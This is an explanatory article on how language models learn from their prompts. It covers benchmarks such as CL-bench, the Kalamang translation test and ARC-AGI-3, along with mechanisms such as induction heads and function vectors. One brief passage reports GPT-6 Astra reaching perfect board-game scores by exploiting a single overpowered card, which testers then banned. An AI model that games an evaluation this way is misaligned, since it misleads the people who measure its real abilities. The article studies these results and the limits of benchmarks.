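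A model's score can drop for reasons other than bad reasoning. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B sorted text into categories and scored 0.91 out of 1 with no examples, 0.64 with two and about 0.78 with five or eight. With examples in the prompt, the model wrote longer answers in which the right category could appear among irrelevant remarks. Some of the drop may therefore come from errors by the program that extracted the category from each answer.

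Examples still help in other tests. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that four examples usually improved GPT-5.2's text classification by 1% to 3%, and often improved Qwen3 8B's by more than 10%. GPT-5.2's score rose from 86.7 to 88.1 out of 100 on news topics, and by almost 4% on detecting sarcasm. People disagree about what counts as sarcastic, and examples show the model what standard the labellers used, which it can't work out by reasoning alone.

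### New rules and facts from long prompts

A model can also learn from a manual or a set of rules, as people do at work. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country or a new programming language, and based the rest on altered facts or on very new or obscure ones. The average input is about 10,000 tokens. GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the documents, so it could rarely answer them from pretraining alone.

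The table shows results for five of the ten models in the February 2026 article. "Finding patterns" covers tasks where the model has to work out a law from data or predict how a simulated system will behave.

| Model | All tasks | Applying rules | Finding patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
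| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 8.0% |

The average over all ten models was 17.2%. These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no checks, and a model must pass all of them to get any credit, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. If the checks were independent and a model had a 92% chance of passing each one, it would solve only 25% of the tasks (0.92^16.6). Real checks are not independent, but a score of 24% doesn't mean that the model missed three quarters of what it read.

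In one task, the document is a manual for controlling delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous goods urgently and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual requires, as well as the drone's number and destination, which the user had given. It failed the task because it passed only two of the four grading checks.

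This mixture of understanding and carelessness was common. Among failed answers, 55% to 66% ignored something in the document, 60% to 66% misapplied something, and many did both. The better models ignored less but misapplied almost as much. More time to reason raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Models did much better at looking up and applying an explicit legal provision than at giving legal advice about a complicated case.

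*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements in CL-bench back to the prompt and found that 72% were stated there outright and only 0.4% could not be derived from it. The paper also tested twelve methods of organising or condensing the documents, which did little better than giving the model the full text. The models' main difficulty is therefore using information that is already in the prompt.

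The companies have since released models that do much better on a related task. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether models can discover physical laws. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 0.9% of first attempts and its successor GPT-5.5 on 21.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 26.4% on the first attempt and 50% when given five attempts. CL-bench's February scores for finding patterns may therefore be a poor guide to current models, although the two tests use different problems.

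### Learning from repeated attempts

A prompt can also contain a record of the model's own earlier attempts. In *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), models took the same test twice. Claude Opus 5 completed 42% of it in the first trial and 48% in the second, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 28% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, from 27% to 40%, but its token count also doubled, so extra computation may account for part of the improvement.

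The software that runs a model and manages its prompts can affect performance as much as the choice of model. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested how well models learn from experience in unfamiliar environments. Claude Opus 5 scored between 51 and 82 depending on the software. In one such program, OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80, GPT-6 Astra scored 76 and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.

Practice doesn't always help. The research organisation Epoch AI had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated and fairly obscure board game, and take notes between games. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, leading models showed no improvement over 30 games. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which it then banned from the test. Perfect scores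 alone don't show that the model learned the trick through practice, because its scores would also have to rise from one game to the next.

### Practical limits

Rearranging the same examples can change a model's answer, even though they still illustrate the same rule. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) cites some proposed methods for finding better orders. It also cites research on calibration, in which the user gives the model an empty question, notes which answer the model tends to give and corrects for that bias. The wording and layout of the examples matter too. For instance, a single fill-in-the-blank example lowered every GPT-3 model's score.

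Long prompts take a lot of computation. With 500 examples of 100 tokens each, the model has to process 50,000 tokens before it answers even a short question. Developers can reduce this by storing the results of that processing and reusing them for the next question, as *AdapShot* does. Models also tend to do worse on long prompts. In Dou and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Length is probably not the only cause, because longer documents may also come with harder tasks.

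A model loses what it learned from its prompt when the session ends, unless someone supplies it again. The simplest remedy is to put the whole record of earlier work back into the prompt. Saving notes instead takes up less space. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods on sequences of related tasks. On the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's page for the benchmark, GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 0.189 using its prompt alone, 0.148 with a memory tool called Mem0 and 0.104 with a notepad. However, its average gain from experience was larger with Mem0, at 0.224 compared with 0.189 for the prompt alone.

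## How a model learns from its prompt

A prompt changes a model's behaviour by changing the numbers that its fixed weights act on. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that each add something to every vector. Attention heads, small units in each layer, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the current token, a head scores every earlier token and then adds in a mixture of their contents, with higher-scoring tokens contributing more. The weights determine how the head calculates the scores, but the scores also depend on the prompt.

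The harder problem is finding out what calculation the weights perform on a set of examples. Researchers have fully traced one such calculation, the induction head, in small networks. They have also proposed three broader explanations: that the model infers the task, that it does something like training internally, and that it condenses the examples into a single vector.

### Induction heads

An induction head completes a sequence that has occurred before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursleys" keeps returning. Their models split the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" comes up again, two heads work together to predict the rest:

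1. A head in an early layer has already added to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for the earlier "leys" therefore records that it followed "urs".
2. A head in a later layer compares the current token, "urs", with these records and gives the earlier "leys" a high score because its record matches.
3. This second head, the induction head, copies "leys" to the current position, which makes the model more likely to predict it next.

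The rule works for any tokens, including ones that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens twice, which it can't have memorised. The rule can also produce wrong predictions. When Mrs Potter first appears in the passage, a model with induction heads predicts "D" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

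To link these heads to in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed while the difference was rising. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports similar timing in small models trained on an artificial labelling task.

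The timing could have another cause, because layers may first begin to work together at that point in training, which would help with many other things. Two experiments make the link more convincing. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't form induction heads, and they never learned much from context. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could match on the preceding token, one-layer transformers did learn from context, and deeper ones started earlier. In small transformers made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning. The researchers did not repeat this test on their full-scale models.

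Some induction heads also match items that are similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head linked words to their translations in English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads like these might account for most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

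### Inferring the task

A model that predicts text well must pick up what kind of document it is reading. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality often follows the name. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that models use the same ability on examples in a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account the examples are evidence about which of the patterns from pretraining the prompt follows. The model's prediction is an average over the possible tasks:

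p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Suppose the only possible tasks are giving a person's nationality and giving their occupation, and the odds of the nationality task are 1 to 10 before any examples. If each example is four times as probable under the nationality task as under the occupation task, it multiplies the odds by four. After three examples, the odds are 1/10 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 6.4 to 1.

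| Examples | Odds for nationality | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 6.4 to 1 | 86% |
| 4 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 102.4 to 1 | 99% |

The second example raises the probability by 33 percentage points and the fifth by only 3, so the account explains why a few examples can help a lot and further ones much less. It also suggests that random labels often do little harm because the rest of each example is still evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues proved that in their setting longer examples reduce errors, partly because the inputs carry information.

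In one experiment, small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text learned from examples in their prompts. A program had generated each training document from one of five "concepts", sets of probabilities for what follows what. Larger transformers learned from prompts better than smaller ones, even when both had the same loss on ordinary text from the same source. This in-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, which left nothing to infer, and when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training.

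The theory assumes that the model predicts its training text perfectly and that the prompt's task is one of the concepts behind that text. It describes the answers an ideal predictor would give but does not explain how a network computes them. It is also hard to test on a real model, because nobody can list every task in trillions of tokens of training text, and almost any success could come from a task that appeared there. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the Bayesian account to explain how a model recognises a skill it already has, but not how it acquires a new one.

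### Gradient descent inside the network

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights in small steps that lower the loss. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the result of such a step on the examples in its prompt without changing its own weights.

Their construction deals with regression, or predicting a number y from an input x. Take the simplest rule, y = wx, with w starting at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors over N examples gives

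w = (η/N) × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_N y_N)

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying by a new input x gives the prediction:

wx = (η/N) × (y₁(x₁x) + y₂(x₂x) + … + y_N(x_N x))

An attention head can calculate the right-hand side. It scores each example by multiplying the example's input by the new input, then adds up the outputs weighted by those scores. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.4 and the new input is 3. The head computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for y = 2x. If the examples are (1, −1) and (2, −2) instead, the same head, with the same weights, computes 0.2 × (−1 × 3 − 2 × 6) = −3, which is correct for y = −x. One step is enough with this step size and these inputs, but most problems need several, and a network can perform one in each layer.

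Such weights could exist without training ever finding them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples. The trained layer made the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also corrected for the curvature of the loss. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) likewise found that transformers solve these problems faster than plain gradient descent would, so "gradient descent" only approximately describes what they do. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites proofs that transformers can also perform standard statistical methods such as least squares.

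It is much less clear whether language models work this way. The networks in these experiments were small and were trained only on simple regression. The exact match also requires a simplified form of attention, without the usual step that turns scores into positive shares adding up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". In regression, a step of gradient descent should clearly adjust w, but nobody has identified an equivalent for a task such as translation. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) also questions whether ordinary attention suits in-context learning on general tasks.

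### Task vectors and function vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives more direct evidence from pretrained language models. The researchers used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They first gave the model the examples with an unrelated query, "Plum →", and saved the last arrow's vector from an intermediate layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →", replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run.

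Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, replacing the examples with a saved vector preserved about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy, so the models did not have to consult the examples while answering. Without examples or a saved vector, they reached only 10 to 20%. The vector could also override examples that were present. When the prompt showed verbs being put into the past tense and the researchers inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

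Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that produce such a vector. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, they selected 10 of the 448 heads. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector for the task.

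Adding this vector to a prompt without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks, including antonyms and English-to-French translation. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When given "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of X 68% of the time with the vector and almost never without it. Adding a vector in the last layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in later layers rather than containing the answers.

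### Which account fits large models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled up to a fifth of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling either type at first seemed to reduce accuracy, because some heads score highly as both. When they disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as little accuracy as when random heads were disabled. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still sharply reduced accuracy, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

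Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Induction heads therefore help a model predict the later part of a long text, while function-vector heads contribute more to few-shot prompting. Much of the apparent disagreement came from calling both abilities in-context learning.

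The two types of head seem to be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads, which are simpler, help training to find function-vector heads. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

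For simple tasks, task and function vectors are the best-supported account of what happens inside pretrained language models. The other accounts may describe the same process in different ways. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and acts like one representative example. Von Oswald's attention layer also computes a weighted sum of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a single Bayesian model of both prompting and steering (changing a language model's behaviour by altering its vectors). A vector could therefore be how a network stores what it has inferred about the task.

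These findings may not carry over to today's leading models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) still tested function vectors on GPT-J and a model with 2 billion parameters. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors failed to replace examples in Google's Gemma 3 models. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers and note that a single vector may not be enough for harder ones, such as multi-step arithmetic. A model that learns a drone manual from its prompt probably needs to keep referring to the text.

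### Where the ability comes from

A language model doesn't need separate training to learn from examples in its prompt, partly because of how words are distributed. A name such as "Dursley" is rare in most writing but appears often in one novel. Linguists call such words bursty. Storing facts about one rare name in the weights lowers the loss very little, but a circuit that reuses information from earlier in a document helps with every rare name.

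In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or use the one given earlier in the sequence, if the character had appeared there. In bursty sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. For the final test, the researchers used two characters that were not in the training data and randomly labelled them 0 and 1, so the network could find the answer only in the sequence.

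Training on more bursty sequences improved the network's performance on this test and reduced how much it memorised. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters. It also became stronger when a character's label could change from one sequence to the next, as the meaning of a word can change between documents.

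Most of these networks were good at either memorising or learning from context, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making some characters much more common than others, according to the formula

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

With α = 1, the hundredth most common character appears a hundredth as often as the most common one, which is roughly how words are distributed in natural languages. At this value, the network memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. With α = 0 it memorised nothing, and with much larger values it lost the ability to learn from context. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduced the effects of burstiness, rare items and skewed frequencies in a minimal network made only of attention layers.

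Long pretraining thus produces a fast learner, much as evolution may have done for people. The type of network also matters. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than guessing in Chan and colleagues' test. But they did better than transformers in Xie and colleagues' artificial language, perhaps because they resemble the process that generated the text. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that giving rare tasks more weight in pretraining makes a model better at picking the right task from its prompt, but worse at generalising when training data is limited.

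### Can a prompt teach something entirely new?

A prompt can supply new content. Induction heads work on random tokens, and Chan and colleagues' networks labelled characters that were not in their training data. Garg et al. (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers on sets of mathematical functions and found that they could learn new functions of the same kind from examples in the prompt. Some of these functions were small neural networks, and the transformers learned them about as well as networks trained on the same examples by gradient descent. The transformers could still learn new functions when the prompts differed in some ways from the training data. In all these cases, however, the model had learned the general procedure during training, and only the particular items or functions were new.

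Models do less well when the kind of task is also new. Xie and colleagues' models failed on all five unfamiliar concepts, although the five concepts used in training may have been too few for the models to learn a more general method. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained models on one part of a range of tasks and tested them on the rest. Training on many similar tasks can produce a method that works on new tasks from the same part of the range but not on tasks outside it.

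Some tasks are only partly new because they combine familiar operations in a new way. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account by Hahn and Goyal in which a model recombines patterns from pretraining to work out the structure of a task. Todd and colleagues found some support for this, since adding the function vectors for two tasks sometimes made a model perform both in combination. Recombination would help explain how models can follow some of the invented laws and programming languages in CL-bench, which people built from familiar ideas. These successes don't show that a prompt can teach an operation with no precedent in training. To test that, researchers would need to know everything the model had trained on, as Xie and colleagues did with their five concepts.

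## People and models learning the same new task

Adults and pretrained models both bring a lot of experience to a new task. Researchers can therefore give them the same unfamiliar material and compare how much extra data each needs, although the two still differ in how much data they have learned from in total. Researchers have tried this with a little-known language, instructions in invented words, grid puzzles and games whose rules are not explained.

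### Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a model can't have learned much of it in pretraining. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, then asked them to translate other sentences. The first author, who had some training in linguistics, learned from the same materials and took the same test.

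The table gives chrF scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short strings of letters. It includes the results Meta published in 2025 for its Llama 4 Maverick model.

| Learner | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Human learner | 57.0 | 51.6 |
| Best model results, 2023 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, half the book | 54.0 | 46.4 |
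| Llama 4 Maverick, whole book | 50.8 | 46.7 |

The human learner had an advantage in 2023 because the whole book was too long for most models' prompts. Tanzer and colleagues prepared shorter extracts for the models, which were about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens long according to *Cartridges* (2025). In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the whole book and reported in *Gemini 1.5* that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. The report's summary did not make the same claim for translation into English. Having the whole book didn't always help, since Maverick translated into Kalamang better with only half of it.

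One learner with a background in linguistics is weak evidence of how well people in general would do, because someone who had never studied grammar might do much worse with a book written for linguists.

The models also may not have learned much from the book's explanations of grammar. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock and colleagues separated these explanations from the book's example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They got similar results by fine-tuning a small translation model on the sentence pairs. The language models were therefore doing something close to ordinary few-shot prompting, and showed little sign that they could read a rule and apply it. Aycock and colleagues tested only models, so nobody knows how much the human learner relied on the explanations.

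Researchers still use the Kalamang materials, but newer models may have been trained on some of them. *SIEVE* (2026), which tests a way of teaching models from written material, prints none of the Kalamang text, to avoid making this more likely.

### Instructions in invented words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used an artificial language that nobody could have seen before. They taught 25 people the meanings of its words through 14 examples. Some words stood for coloured circles, and others for what to do with them. If "dax" is a red circle and "dax fep" is three red circles, then "fep" probably means "three times". A person who also knows that "wif" is a green circle should respond to "wif fep" with three green circles.

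People gave exactly the right sequence for about 81% of new instructions. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving one circle for each word. A small transformer with no pretraining on human language got 82% right and made similar kinds of mistakes.

However, the network had practised on 100,000 other instruction languages, each with its own word meanings, while the people had probably never done such an exercise. Lake and Baroni had also included typical human errors in the network's training. The network's skill was narrow. On a separate test, a network trained the same way got every instruction wrong when the answer had to be longer than any in its training.

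GPT-4, which was trained on far more text but not on this exercise, did worse. According to *Nature*'s news report on the study, it failed between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the task. Here, training on the right kind of problem helped more than training on an enormous amount of general text. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, so its result is a poor guide to current models.

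### Grid puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, runs contests on tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. Its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, released in March 2025, each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, a puzzle might contain several shapes with holes and a small key in one corner. The pairs would show that each shape takes the colour the key gives for its number of holes.

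More than 400 people without special training tried the puzzles, taking about five minutes on each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. The human score of 100% is therefore the group's combined score, and a typical member would score less.

The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24%. It used a 4-billion-parameter model that was trained on artificially generated puzzles and then trained further during the test. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%. Part of the difference comes from the contest's limit on computing power.

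### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys, an undo button and, in some games, click on a cell. The game changes only when the player makes a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, and discover that touching another object changes the block's shape. The level might end when that shape matches a pattern elsewhere on the screen. Later levels combine several such discoveries.

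Dubey and colleagues had to disguise an ordinary game to remove its familiar cues. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of these cues by design, including letters, numbers and pictures of things like keys. Players can still use basic ideas about objects, symmetry and gravity.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's description of the test, gives this formula for a level:

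S = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human median scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than the median can score slightly more than 100% on a level, which helps offset a low score on another.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches people on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and fails level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

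*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves in the game count, so a model can simulate hundreds of possibilities before pressing a key. People can also think before they move, but they had about 20 minutes per game. The score measures how much a player learns from each action and leaves out the computation behind it.

### How well people did

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. It paid each person about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game, and about ten people tried each game. The foundation kept only games that at least two people finished.

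Many attempts can fail even if people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, at the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35.

Some of the failures probably came from a lack of effort. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted under six minutes, less than the median successful one, and a stuck player could earn another $5 sooner by moving on. But the human figure in the formula leaves out everyone who failed the level. To score 100%, a model has to match a typical successful player on each level, which most participants didn't do.

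### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The table shows how scores rose over six months on the semi-private games, the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. A harness is the software that passes the game to a model and returns its moves.

| Model | Month | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
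| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25% when the benchmark launched. The ARC Prize Foundation was then comparing models with the second-best of ten human players, and it switched to the median player soon afterwards.

The squared formula exaggerates the rise. A model that finished every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people would score about 30%, the same as Opus 5. The March models must have failed to finish most levels, which is why they scored so low. To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has used five times as many actions as people on a level, but a model that finished every level just within that limit would still score 4%.

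Memory accounts for much of the difference between Astra's two scores. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort:

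| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra effort helped Astra a lot when it had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it could keep its reasoning. Without its earlier reasoning, the model presumably had to work out the same things repeatedly. People don't lose their train of thought after every key press, so the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning, gives the fairer comparison with them. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike.

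OpenAI had argued in July that memory was the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material, compared with 7.8% on the official harness. That is nearly five times as high, but OpenAI's own article is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Chollet accepted settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, but he still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test's format.

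Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure must come from runs with the Provider Adapter, because its 62.7% score with the Standard harness is far too low for a model that did so well. Playing the 55 games with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, or $340 a game. The human testers cost less than $20 a game, at about nine games a session.

The format of the games may also have held models back. People see a coloured picture, while a model typically receives a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. The foundation disagrees, citing a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, TR87, without changing the format. But the harness let the model write programs to search and transform its record of the game, which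 could make up for poor perception.

The foundation also notes that Opus 4.6 still scored 0% with the Duke harness on BP35, a game the harness's designers had not seen. It concludes that specially built harnesses don't carry over to new games. BP35 is a poor test of this, since hardly any people finished it either, while half of those who tried TR87 finished that game.

### The claim that models fail at unseen games

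Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues were much more pessimistic in 2026. Their paper, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, predicts "almost certain failure" for a language model playing a game it has not seen before. Togelius had also updated an older game benchmark for language models. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he said of the models, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

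The first ARC-AGI-3 scores fitted this claim well, but Astra's don't. Astra finished nearly all of the 55 games, which were hidden from its developers, so the claim no longer holds for language models in general.

Togelius and his colleagues want a much harder test, in which a model plays any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store without training on them, after only as much playing time as a person would need. Many of those games take hours, run in real time and have no single goal, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 game takes a few minutes and pauses until the player moves. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn a long adventure game. Leading models also showed no improvement over 30 rounds of the board game in Epoch AI's test.

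*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin, Togelius and colleagues, 2025) presents a test between these extremes. It uses arcade-style games written in a simple description language, so researchers can produce new games and levels quickly. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, though they can still train on games of the same general type.

### Fast learning or practice

A developer could raise a model's score by training it on many similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Models receive those puzzles as grids of digits. During a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model had almost certainly learned it from ARC puzzles in its training data.

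A developer can give a model this kind of practice without the hidden puzzles. The model generates puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of these puzzles, a new one will rarely be very different from one the model has seen.

The foundation tried to make this harder with ARC-AGI-3. It published only 25 of the 135 games and made the hidden ones different in kind from the public ones. It also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code that two separate programs would need. These precautions make it hard to memorise solutions, but a company can still build its own games in the same format, which has been public since a preview in July 2025.

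The evidence on Opus 5 is mixed. The foundation credits its jump on ARC-AGI-3 to better logical reasoning, and observed it writing equations to describe reflections in a game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles could also explain the gain, since Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. The article cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

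Opus 5 knew the rules of some games before its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. This is good evidence that it relied on a strong prior for those games, though it doesn't show where the prior came from. Ning's results also depend on one person's choice of games.

The foundation reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This looks like real learning during the game, but reinforcement learning on many other games could have taught Astra to do this, much as practice on 100,000 invented languages taught Lake and Baroni's network to work out the next one. Both explanations can be true, because practice can make a model a fast learner. They differ on how well the skill should hold up when a game departs from the ones used in training. Witness suggests that Opus 5's skill holds up only partly,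 and Astra needs a similar test.

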